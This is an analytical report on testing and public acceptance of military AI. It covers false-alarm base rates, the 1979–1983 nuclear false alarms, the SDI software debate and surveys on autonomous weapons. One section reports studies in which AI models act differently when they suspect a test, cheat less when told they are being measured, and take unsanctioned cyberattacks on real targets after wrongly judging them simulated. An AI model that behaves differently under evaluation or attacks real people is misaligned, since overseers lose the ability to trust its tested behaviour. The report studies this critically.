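Simulation can provide enough trials, because a computer can run 30,000 battles overnight. But the enemy in those battles is the one the programmers imagined. Testers would then be unsure whether the simulator is accurate, and they would need a real war to check that too.

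Wars produce thousands of real uses, particularly of software that recommends targets. These uses can serve as trials only if somebody finds out which recommendations were wrong. The evidence may lie under a collapsed building, and the people best placed to look for it usually belong to the force that dropped the bomb. Even if they counted the errors honestly, the people living near the first 30,000 targets would suffer the harm from any errors made during the trial.

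Tests can justify a claim such as "fewer than one failure in 100 against this drone, in this weather". A promise of one failure in 10,000 in wartime has to rest mostly on something else, such as knowledge of the design or a person who can catch the errors.

### Why an alarm about a rare attack is usually false

Systems that warn of nuclear attack would have a further problem even if everyone knew their exact error rates. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000. A sensor catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Its manufacturer could truthfully advertise that it is right on 99.9% of days.

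Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, one would expect one real attack, which the sensor would almost certainly catch, and about 100 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 101 would be real. The exact calculation is

P(attack, given an alarm) = (0.00001 × 0.99) / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. A sensor that caught every attack would barely change this figure, because nearly all the alarms come from days when nothing happened. To make an alarm as likely to be true as false, the manufacturer would have to cut false alarms to about one in 100,000 days. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 days without a false alarm to demonstrate that, which is more than 800 years.

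Adding a second sensor helps more. If it is as good as the first and its errors have different causes, then when both sound an alarm on the same day, the attack is real about 91% of the time. If both sensors run the same faulty software, the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

How much an alarm means also depends on how likely an attack was before it sounded:

| Chance of an attack that day | Chance that an alarm from one sensor is real |
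|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |

The left-hand column comes from a leader's or an officer's view of the adversary, because no sensor can supply it. In a crisis, fear may shape that view as much as evidence does. An AI system that reported a 91% chance of attack would have based that figure partly on such a guess, and the leader reading it might not know who had made the guess.

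### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing, and called off the alert within minutes.

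On 3 June 1980, American screens again showed incoming missiles, this time in numbers that kept changing and made no sense. Bomber crews started their engines. The failure of a cheap computer chip had caused the false alarm, and it caused another three days later.

Officials reassured the public that the false alarms had not brought the country close to war, because people had recognised the machines' mistakes. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated and largely agreed. They also revealed that in 18 months the warning system had produced about 150 false alarms serious enough for officers to assess whether they indicated an attack. That is one every three or four days, far more often than the sensor in the example above.

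The reassurance was true, but the record alone gave it little support. If we treat each of those false alarms as a trial, 150 trials without a war show only that the chance of war from such an alarm was probably below 2%. At about 100 alarms a year, a risk near 2% per alarm would have been intolerable. The officers' procedure was a much better reason for confidence, because they could consult separate sensors and were free to disbelieve the screen. The frequent false alarms may even have helped by teaching them to doubt it. Officers with a more reliable system that gave one false alarm in ten years would have much less practice at catching its errors.

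On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, and ground radar could not yet confirm or rule out an attack. Stanislav Petrov doubted the warning because he thought the United States would hardly begin a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently caused the false alarm. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before, so an attack probably seemed more likely than usual, and Petrov later said that he had been far from certain.

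This story shows that a person can use knowledge the machine lacks, in this case an idea of what a real attack would look like. It doesn't prove that a human in the loop makes nuclear weapons safe, though people often cite it as proof. One success is compatible with almost any failure rate, and another officer on duty that night might have passed the warning on.

### Star Wars and the software nobody could test

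Six months before Petrov's alarm, President Reagan had asked American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, would have left even less time for human judgement like Petrov's. The best time to destroy a missile is in the first few minutes of flight, while its engine burns brightly and before it releases warheads and decoys, so a defence that waited for the president's decision would act too late.

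The shield that President Reagan was promoting would have formally transferred the decision to respond from the president to a machine. At a Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1984, senators asked whether computers would replace the president's decision. Administration officials, including Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth, acknowledged that the first response might have to be automatic. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he would be out of the decision, and Keyworth replied that he had not.

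An automatic defence would depend on its software. *Star Wars*, a chapter on the professional responsibility of computer scientists, opens with a passage from the April 1985 journal *Science*, which estimated that the software would need up to 100 million lines of error-free code. Edward Wegman of the Office of Naval Research told the journal that nobody wanted "a few lines of bad code" to set off a nuclear weapon by mistake.

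Parnas joined an advisory panel on this software in May 1985 and resigned on 28 June. The panel paid $1,000 a day, according to his later essay *SDI* (1988). He had consulted extensively on defence projects and spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft, and he did not oppose military work. He sent eight short essays with his resignation, and their main argument was about what anyone could know before a war.

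Besides not knowing what decoys the enemy would use, programmers could not predict which sensors, weapons and communication links would survive, or how much computing the battle would demand. Some software keeps working at a lower standard after damage. Parnas had seen this succeed only under four conditions, none of which a nuclear war would meet: engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm.

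Parnas also observed that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and debugging notes covered the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defence would be used for one short period, with no time for debugging and hardly any for human intervention. Parnas concluded that the country would "never be able to believe, with any confidence" that it had succeeded.

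This conclusion holds even if the software would work perfectly the first time, because neither the president nor the Soviet Union would have good reason to expect it to.

Rebecca Slayton, a historian of these debates, made a similar point about missile defence in general in a talk, according to R&D World's report *Who Speaks for Science?* Her *Speaking as scientists* compares the computer professionals with the physicists who joined the dispute. The physicists discussed Star Wars in terms of simple systems and fundamental laws, and the computer professionals in terms of complex systems and how people produce them. That difference made the computer professionals easier to contradict, because no law of nature limits how good a program can be.

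Defenders of the programme used this opening. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985), from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, argues that no principle of computer science rules out writing 10 million or 100 million correct lines of code. It cites AT&T's telephone switching software, which had close to 50 million lines and worked. It says mathematical methods and simulation can help make software reliable where ordinary debugging is too dangerous. It also accuses the critics of exaggerating their technical knowledge to support a political cause.

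The draft is right that no theorem forbids such a program. It is a good answer to Anthony Ralston, a computer scientist it quotes as saying that software problems "doom" the system to failure. It is a weaker answer to Parnas, because telephone software runs under real conditions every day and engineers can repair it when it fails. In January 1990, a fault in newly updated switching software crippled AT&T's long-distance network for about nine hours. Engineers corrected the fault, and people made their calls the next day.

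The Eastport group, a panel that advised the programme, offered a better reply in December 1985. It criticised the centralised designs that contractors had proposed and recommended loosely connected parts that could fight independently. Testers could then examine a small part and infer how the whole would perform. This would have made testing easier and reduced the damage from any single error. But the inference holds only if the parts fail independently, and a decoy that fooled one of them might have fooled them all.

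Some of Parnas's pessimism about tools is now out of date. Computers now check proofs about programs that nobody could have handled in 1985. But a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and someone still has to specify what an unfamiliar decoy will look like. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, so the dispute was never settled, and it has returned with Golden Dome, the current American plan for a missile shield.

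### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations hold only if a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Even software without a mind can break this assumption. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and pollute less during it. Regulators could have repeated the laboratory test 30,000 times without discovering that the cars polluted more on the road.

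Nobody has to program the difference into general-purpose AI models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests such models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that developers cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the findings in the Chinese outlet 凤凰网.

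A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and one that raised the same suspicion in 96% of ordinary tasks might act identically in both settings. The 96% figure therefore does not show that the model behaved well only because it was being tested. Testers need to know how much the suspicion changes behaviour, and the evidence on this is patchy.

Anthropic's researchers looked for signs inside the models that awareness of a test had influenced a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that they found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for the company's Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

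A small experiment suggests that a new version of a model can respond much more strongly than the previous one to being told that its behaviour is being measured. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put models in an environment that tempted them to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. With that line, cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for the previous version, Fable 5.1. The work took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

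*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar real work. It found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Being told the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from being told an incorrect one.

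Taken together, these studies suggest that whether a model does better or worse in tests than in use depends on the model and on what it takes the test to be measuring. A buyer therefore cannot assume that test results err on the side of caution, or apply a standard correction. Running more trials doesn't help either. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 tasks when something about the task looks like a test, and once in 100 otherwise. It would have about a three in four chance of passing 30,000 test trials without a failure. The buyer would then announce a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, although the rate in use would be 1 in 100.

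A model can also mistake real life for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity exercise in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with a live internet connection. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

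In 1979 a warning system presented an exercise as a real attack. A model advising a leader in a nuclear crisis could mistake a real crisis for an exercise, because nearly everything it had learned about decisions to launch would presumably have come from fiction, history and war games. This is speculation, since none of these studies involved a military system. A program that only picks out vehicles in photographs can't recognize a test, but armed forces are also buying general-purpose models.

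A system's suspicion that it is being tested also weakens the third part of a safety promise, the way to stop the system. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning and block anything harmful. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

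Developers have admitted some of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and cited incidents in cybersecurity tests. When a company publishes a less favourable estimate of its own product, outsiders have some reason to believe its next one, although the company is still assessing itself.

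The most useful remedy is to compare tests with real use. OpenAI has begun to track the gap that Hsu and Arnesen measured, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models in use alongside fixed tests. An army could do something similar with software that sorts intelligence or recognises vehicles. It could run the software silently beside its analysts for a year and compare their answers before anyone acts on them. An army would learn less this way about a system that advises on whether to start a war, because the year would almost certainly include no case in which starting one was right.

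## What the public will accept from machines in war

Citizens seldom see the results when an army tests new software alongside its analysts. Most know little about military AI and judge it by the AI they encounter in daily life, their views on war and the information in survey questions. Large majorities tell pollsters that a human should make the final decision to kill. In one experiment, though, many Americans preferred an autonomous drone to one with a human pilot after reading that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to hit civilians.

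### Six military uses of AI in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Ipsos ran the survey online between January and March 2026. In the three uses that do not directly involve killing, AI finds enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommends evacuation routes, or controls drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies possible targets for air strikes, suggests ways to attack during combat, or runs a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

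In every country, people on average rated the non-lethal uses above the lethal ones, and the system that kills by itself lowest. The table gives average ratings for two of the lethal uses. The last column shows how strongly the same respondents agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

| Country | AI identifies targets for air strikes | AI destroys enemy units by itself | Machines should never decide on life and death |
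|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| China | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |

The paper gives the midpoint of its 1-to-7 scale as 3.5, but it is 4. By that standard, people in every country found every use acceptable on average, except for the autonomous system in the United Kingdom. The British average for that system is within sampling error of neutral, and the German average is only just above neutral.

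The average near 4 reflects disagreement rather than most people having no strong view. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread, was 1.97 for the autonomous system in the United States and 1.94 in the United Kingdom, compared with 1.43 in China. It would have been 2 if respondents had picked each number from 1 to 7 equally often.

These averages also leave out people who answered "cannot assess" and rated none of the six uses. Their share ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger moral objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to give no rating, so the averages may slightly overstate public acceptance.

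The last two columns are hard to reconcile. Someone who applied the principle consistently would give two scores that add up to about 8, such as 7 for the principle and 1 for the machine that breaks it. The Italian averages add up to 10.8, so many Italians must have given high scores to both. This is probably partly because the question described a defence system attacking enemy units on a battlefield and mentioned no civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect an offensive weapon to meet more moral opposition. Some people also tend to agree with any survey statement, particularly one that sounds decent.

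The ratings for target identification may matter more to the question of who decides on force than the ratings for the autonomous system. People in all nine countries found it acceptable on average for AI to identify targets for air strikes, but they were not told how long an officer would spend checking each one. Israel's Lavender system fits the description, although one officer spent only 20 seconds on each target. The public is most uneasy about formally handing the decision to a machine, and more relaxed about decision-support systems, which officers can use to hand over the decision without any change in the rules.

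### Views of AI, of war and of other countries

Jungherr and colleagues combined the six ratings into an index of support for military AI and looked for attitudes that predicted it. The strongest predictor was belief in AI's benefits to society, which they measured with questions about economic growth, government planning, political parties' communication with voters and threats to humanity's existence, but none about armies. With the other attitudes held equal, people who scored one point higher on this belief scored 0.45 points higher on support. The next strongest predictor was hawkishness, a readiness to see military force as necessary, at 0.17 points.

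Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to the index (−0.01), which may be because most of the six uses do not involve a machine killing by itself. When the researchers analysed the autonomous lethal system separately, moral opposition clearly reduced support, but belief in AI's benefits had a link to support about four times as strong. They had not planned this analysis in advance, but its results fit the way people rated the six uses.

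If everyday experience of AI makes people more willing to see it in weapons, their trust is poorly calibrated, because a chatbot's skill at writing letters doesn't show whether a targeting program can tell a rocket launcher from a lorry. The survey can't establish that experience has this effect, since it measured every attitude at the same time. People who like new technology may simply favour AI both in everyday life and in weapons.

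*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that attitudes depend heavily on what AI is for, with more scepticism where people see it as replacing judgement or threatening their rights. This can be true alongside the previous finding. Enthusiasts and sceptics may both think worse of an AI weapon than of an AI that helps doctors, while the enthusiasts still think better of the weapon than the sceptics do.

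People who thought AI was risky supported its military use slightly more (0.10), although Jungherr and colleagues had expected them to oppose it. The risks were mass unemployment, loss of control over our lives, manipulation of voters and a threat to humanity's existence. The researchers suggest that some respondents fear AI because they think it is powerful, and conclude that their own country must not leave it to an enemy. Alternatively, someone who rates the risks highly may just consider AI important, or know enough about it to see both its dangers and its uses. Some people may also tick high numbers throughout a survey, which would make their scores for benefits, risks and support rise together.

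An experiment gives some support to the idea that fear of enemies makes people more willing to accept autonomous weapons. *AI on the Battlefield?* (DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, 2025) surveyed 2,500 Americans and found that they viewed lethal autonomous weapons more favourably after learning that rivals or allies were already developing them. Competition from other countries did not change support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. A government could therefore find public backing for both an arms race and an agreement to end it.

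Trust in the major powers mattered less than Jungherr and colleagues had expected. They asked how far people trusted the United States, Russia and China to behave responsibly in the world, and predicted that distrust would increase support for military AI. Across all nine countries together, trust in none of the three had a clear link with support. Within particular countries, some links appeared:

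- In Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, people who trusted Russia less supported military AI more.
- In the United States and the United Kingdom, people who trusted the United States more supported military AI more.
- Trust in China had no clear link with support anywhere, including in Taiwan.

These links are small. The researchers estimate that a Finn who did not trust Russia at all would score only about 0.3 points higher on the seven-point scale than a similar Finn who trusted it completely. The American result is the most relevant to whether humans keep the decision to use force, because Americans were rating their own country. Those who trusted it more were slightly more willing to let it use AI, as one would expect if trusted leaders have more freedom to automate. The researchers found no such link in China, where people's trust in their own country averaged 6.17 out of 7 and varied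 little.

### When the autonomous drone makes fewer mistakes

In surveys like this one, people have to imagine how well the machine works. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how people respond when they are given that information. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Intelligence had located a suspected training camp in a village, and the commander could attack with a missile from either of two drones. A human pilot would choose the target for one drone, and a computer program would choose it for the other. Everyone read that either drone might mistake civilians for insurgents.

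The researchers then divided the respondents at random into five groups. One group learned nothing more. The other four read how likely each drone was to misidentify civilians, according to data from earlier operations. Two of these groups read that the risks were equal, and one of the two also read about officers' responsibility. The third read that the risk was somewhat higher with the remote-controlled drone, and the fourth that it was much higher. Respondents could say that they wanted neither drone, but then still had to choose one.

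Only 7% of people who learned nothing about the risks preferred the autonomous drone. The paper compares the groups by odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who chose the autonomous drone divided by the number who didn't, so 7% corresponds to odds of 7 to 93. The odds were twice as high among people who read that the risks were equal, and another ten times as high among those who read that the remote-controlled drone was somewhat riskier. Describing it as much riskier multiplied the odds by only a further 1.24, which could easily be chance. Applying these ratios in turn to the odds of 7 to 93 gives approximate shares for the other groups.

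| What people read about the risk to civilians | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The increase from 7% to 13% is weakly supported, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who could not recall the risk figures, or when they weighted the sample to resemble the American population. The increase from 13% to 61% is far too large for such problems to explain.

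People seem to assume that machines make more mistakes than humans. The researchers gave another 300 Americans the same story without any figures and asked them to guess the risks. On average, they put the chance of misidentification at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Those who thought the autonomous drone was safer were more likely to prefer it, but those who thought the two were about equally safe still tended to choose the human pilot.

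This remaining preference resembles algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice because it comes from a machine. The preference may not be strong, however. In a forced choice, someone who slightly prefers a human counts the same as someone who is appalled by the drones.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka also tested whether concern for human dignity explained the opposition. A month later, they asked 836 of the same respondents whether even terrorists deserve dignified treatment, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an autonomous execution machine would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously than existing methods. People with greater concern for dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. But the link was not statistically significant among those who had read that the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

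In another survey, 71% of 1,037 Americans saw no difference in dignity between being killed by a drone controlled by a person and by one controlled by a program. But 41% of respondents thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing, and one respondent in the main experiment explained that "Humans have compassion, computers don't." Dignity is prominent in arguments for a ban, but it may be a poor description of what troubles people.

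### Moral objections and conditional ones

*Morally opposed?* (2026), by Michael Horowitz and Sarah Maxey, examines why people oppose autonomous weapons. According to Jungherr and colleagues' summary, some opponents hold a moral conviction that humans must make life-or-death decisions, while others object because of what they expect the weapons to do. Better technology could win over people worried about the weapons' effects, but it gives those with a moral conviction no reason to change their minds.

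The drone experiment gives a rough estimate of how many Americans belong to each camp. About one in eight accepted the autonomous drone when it was no safer than the alternative. Nearly half accepted it only if it was safer, but a slight advantage was enough. About a third rejected it even when it was much safer. The estimate compares different groups of people, and those who rejected the much safer drone may include some who disbelieved the figures as well as those with a moral conviction.

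Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment that would distinguish more clearly between people who want the machine to perform better and people who object to the machine itself. They planned to offer about 1,500 American adults a choice between human decisions and an AI system, either in weapons or in courts. The AI system starts out no better than the humans, then its advantage grows in steps from 1% to as much as 100%. The step at which someone accepts it shows how large an advantage they require, and anyone who refuses at every step probably objects to the machine itself.

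Their design also tests whether participants will give up money to act on their views. Participants in the weapons group can change a $100 donation to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. They would receive a bonus of 75 cents for leaving the donation alone, 50 cents for raising or lowering it by $50, and nothing for cancelling or doubling it. Only one participant, drawn at random, has their choice carried out. The sums are tiny, but almost every other finding about public attitudes to military AI comes from answers that cost the respondent nothing.

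Allison and colleagues found that people's moral judgments about some types of weapons, such as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, are hard to change. The drone experiment suggests that autonomy does not yet carry a comparable taboo, since a slightly lower risk to civilians was enough to change most people's choice. However, the two studies addressed different questions, and nobody has yet seen an autonomous weapon cause the kind of horror that gas did in the First World War.

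For *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann ran a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted similarly to the risk of hitting the wrong target, and Chinese respondents were the most supportive of autonomous weapons overall. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. This removes one doubt about the earlier experiment, in which participants might have cared less about errors because the targets were Boko Haram.

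### Whom people blame when a machine kills civilians

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a machine's mistakes. In the survey of 1,037 Americans, 57% thought it would be harder to hold anyone legally accountable for civilians killed by an autonomous drone than by a remote-controlled one, and 55% thought it would be harder to assign moral responsibility. Yet people who believed this were no less likely than others to choose the autonomous drone.

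Promising accountability did not make people more willing to use the autonomous drone either. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, one group read that officers in the chain of command had to minimise the risk to civilians and would answer for any unlawful killing. This group was no more willing than the group that read only that the risks were equal. Respondents may have assumed that someone would answer for the deaths anyway, or they may have doubted the promise. Of the 216 people who were told nothing about the risks and explained their choice in their own words, only 8 mentioned responsibility.

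Responsibility could matter more after an accident than before one. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how much a system did by itself. People blamed a drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone had more autonomy. People's trust in one another also fell as autonomy rose.

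It is fair to blame operators less for what they could not control, but doing so gives officers a reason to let the machine choose targets, because an officer who mistakenly approves a target can expect more blame than one who left the choice to the machine. Unless the commander who sent the weapon or the minister who bought it takes on the blame that the operator escapes, automation means that everyone involved except the victims faces lighter consequences for a deadly mistake. Human control would also no longer be meaningful, because no person would answer for the result.

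Zwald and colleagues found that autonomy had little effect on people's trust in a system's reliability. This is hard to reconcile with the guesses of 55% and 37% in the drone survey. The difference may come from how the researchers asked. People who compare two drones have to decide which is worse, and a human pilot is an obvious reason to prefer one, but they may give autonomy less thought when they judge a single system. If so, a government would meet less suspicion if it presented an autonomous weapon by itself than if it presented it beside a human-controlled alternative.

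### Supporting a machine without trusting it

People can support the use of a machine they do not trust. Kreps, George and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, showed 1,008 Americans descriptions of AI in armed drones, surgery, police surveillance, self-driving cars and social media moderation. The descriptions varied at random in how much the AI did by itself, who regulated it, and whether it was right 85%, 90% or 99% of the time. People rated on a five-point scale whether they supported each use of AI and whether they trusted it. Support exceeded trust, most clearly for police surveillance.

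In a second experiment, on armed drones, driverless cars and social media, Kreps and colleagues looked for the reasons. They found that people feared missing out on something others were using, hoped that later versions would deserve more trust, thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and expected efficiency gains. For weapons, the fear of missing out resembles a finding by DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel, whose respondents became more favourable to autonomous weapons when they learned that other countries were developing them.

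People often rely on things they doubt, so the gap between support and trust that Kreps and colleagues call a paradox is not very puzzling, and it is even less so for weapons. Trust means accepting vulnerability, and an American who approves of a drone strike in Nigeria is not at risk of being hit by mistake. The people at risk are the villagers there, whom no survey asked. A patient deciding whether to let a robot operate has much more reason to make sure they trust it first.

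A poll showing low trust in military AI therefore does not prove that the public wants the military to stop using it. A leader could deploy a system that most citizens distrust and still have their support, especially if a rival has one too.

### Why a general question and a scenario get different answers

American polls from early 2026 seem to show firm opposition to letting machines decide. On 25 February, the polling company Morning Consult questioned 1,976 adults for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. In the resulting *Flash Survey* (2026), 79% said that the final decision to use lethal force should "always" rest with a human, and Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to say so. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured researching but not deploying them, and 13% opposed even research.

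Morning Consult surveyed another 2,200 adults in March for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports that 75% agreed that wartime decisions to kill should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be "left entirely to AI systems". Both polls took place during a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had refused to allow the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The advocacy group had an interest in the result, because its president had joined other former officials in asking Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, but the think tank's poll had a similar result.

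The wording of the March question makes it easy to agree. Few people would defend leaving such decisions "entirely" to AI, or oppose judgement that is "meaningful". Someone who wants an officer to examine every target could agree, and so could someone who thinks a general only needs to set the rules in advance.

Earlier international polls described the weapons in more detail but still offered no alternative. In 2018, Ipsos explained that lethal autonomous weapons could select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike existing drones, and asked how people felt about using them in war. Its report, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, found 22% support overall, though supporters outnumbered opponents in India by 50% to 37%. In China, 60% were opposed, whereas Chinese respondents in 2026 gave the autonomous defence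 system an average of 4.98 out of 7. Opinion may have changed since 2018, and a "defence system" that destroys enemy units also sounds better than a "lethal autonomous weapon".

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports almost the same result from a December 2020 poll in 28 countries, with 62% opposed and 21% in favour. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which Human Rights Watch co-founded, commissioned the poll. Of the opponents, 66% said that such weapons would cross a moral line, 53% that they would be unaccountable and 42% that they might malfunction. Experiments suggest almost the reverse order of importance, so people may not know in advance what would change their minds. In those experiments, information about mistakes changed people's choices far more than an assurance of accountability did.

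A simple rule shows how one person can sincerely give both kinds of answer. Let h be the risk of error someone expects from a human, m the risk they expect from a machine, and k the extra safety they demand before letting a machine decide. They accept the machine if h − m is greater than k. A general question states neither risk, so people use their own guesses. The average guesses in the drone survey were 37% for a human and 55% for a machine, which makes h − m equal to −18 percentage points. Anyone with those guesses will say no unless they prefer machines. The experiment stated both risks, so the answers depended much more on k, which was small for many people.

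If people came to believe that machines make fewer mistakes than humans, the majorities against autonomous weapons could shrink or disappear without anyone's values changing. In Morning Consult's February 2026 survey, three-quarters of respondents said that AI was "not yet" reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight, which suggests that some might drop their objection if AI became more reliable. The 79% who want a human to "always" decide seem firmer, but the pollsters did not ask what they would say if the human killed more civilians than a machine would.

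This new belief would not have to be true, since a false risk figure could change opinion as much as an accurate one if people trusted its source. In the experiment, the researchers supplied the risk figures and presented them as data from earlier operations. In reality, an army or a manufacturer would supply them, and wartime trials can rarely support a precise error rate. It is also unclear whom the public would trust to check the figures. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted on decisions about AI, 22% named an independent scientific or ethics board, 14% the military and 14% AI companies, while 25% were unsure.

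A figure can also mislead through the human it uses for comparison. A manufacturer could truthfully report that its system makes fewer mistakes than an officer who has 20 seconds for each target, but leave out how it compares with one who has five minutes and separate intelligence. People who want humans to keep the decision could work on the human error rate as well as the machine's. Giving officers more time and better information would reduce their errors and shrink the machine's advantage.

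If people support a weapon because of its low error rate, an accident may end that support. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka cite evidence from psychology that people forgive humans' mistakes more readily than machines'. A system that was safer on average could lose the public's confidence after one widely reported massacre, even if human pilots would have killed more people over the same period.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka conclude that a ban on autonomous weapons might lose public support if the weapons became better than humans at telling civilians from fighters. They advise campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the moral one. That is sensible advice for winning support now, because many people who aren't persuaded by the moral argument do fear mistakes. But support based on that fear could fall if the weapons improved, or if advertising convinced people that they had,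 and the moral argument alone might keep only about a third of Americans in favor of a ban.

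## How far soldiers trust machine advice, in experiments and in war

Voters can influence whether an army buys a targeting system, but soldiers decide whether to follow its advice. In experiments, soldiers usually keep to their own judgment when a machine's advice conflicts with it, and some trust advice less when it comes from a machine than when the same advice comes from a human. Yet Israeli officers have described approving machine-recommended targets in Gaza after a few seconds each. Requiring a human to approve each target is a real safeguard if soldiers behave in war as they do in experiments, but if they behave as those officers described, the machine is already making the decision.

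### Following and rejecting advice

Advice can be right or wrong, and a soldier can follow it or reject it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the four combinations these names:

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The soldier follows it** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **The soldier rejects it** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

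Counting outcomes like this doesn't show whether people could have noticed a machine's error, or why they rejected its good advice. A soldier may have rejected it because a trusted colleague disagreed, not because it came from a machine. To separate these reasons, researchers have to give people the same advice from a human and from a machine and compare the results.

Automation bias also includes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. A sentry who stops watching the road because a motion sensor is on makes this error when the sensor misses someone. Kahn and colleagues could not test for errors of omission because everyone in their experiment answered before any advice arrived.

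### Cadets and civilians identify aircraft

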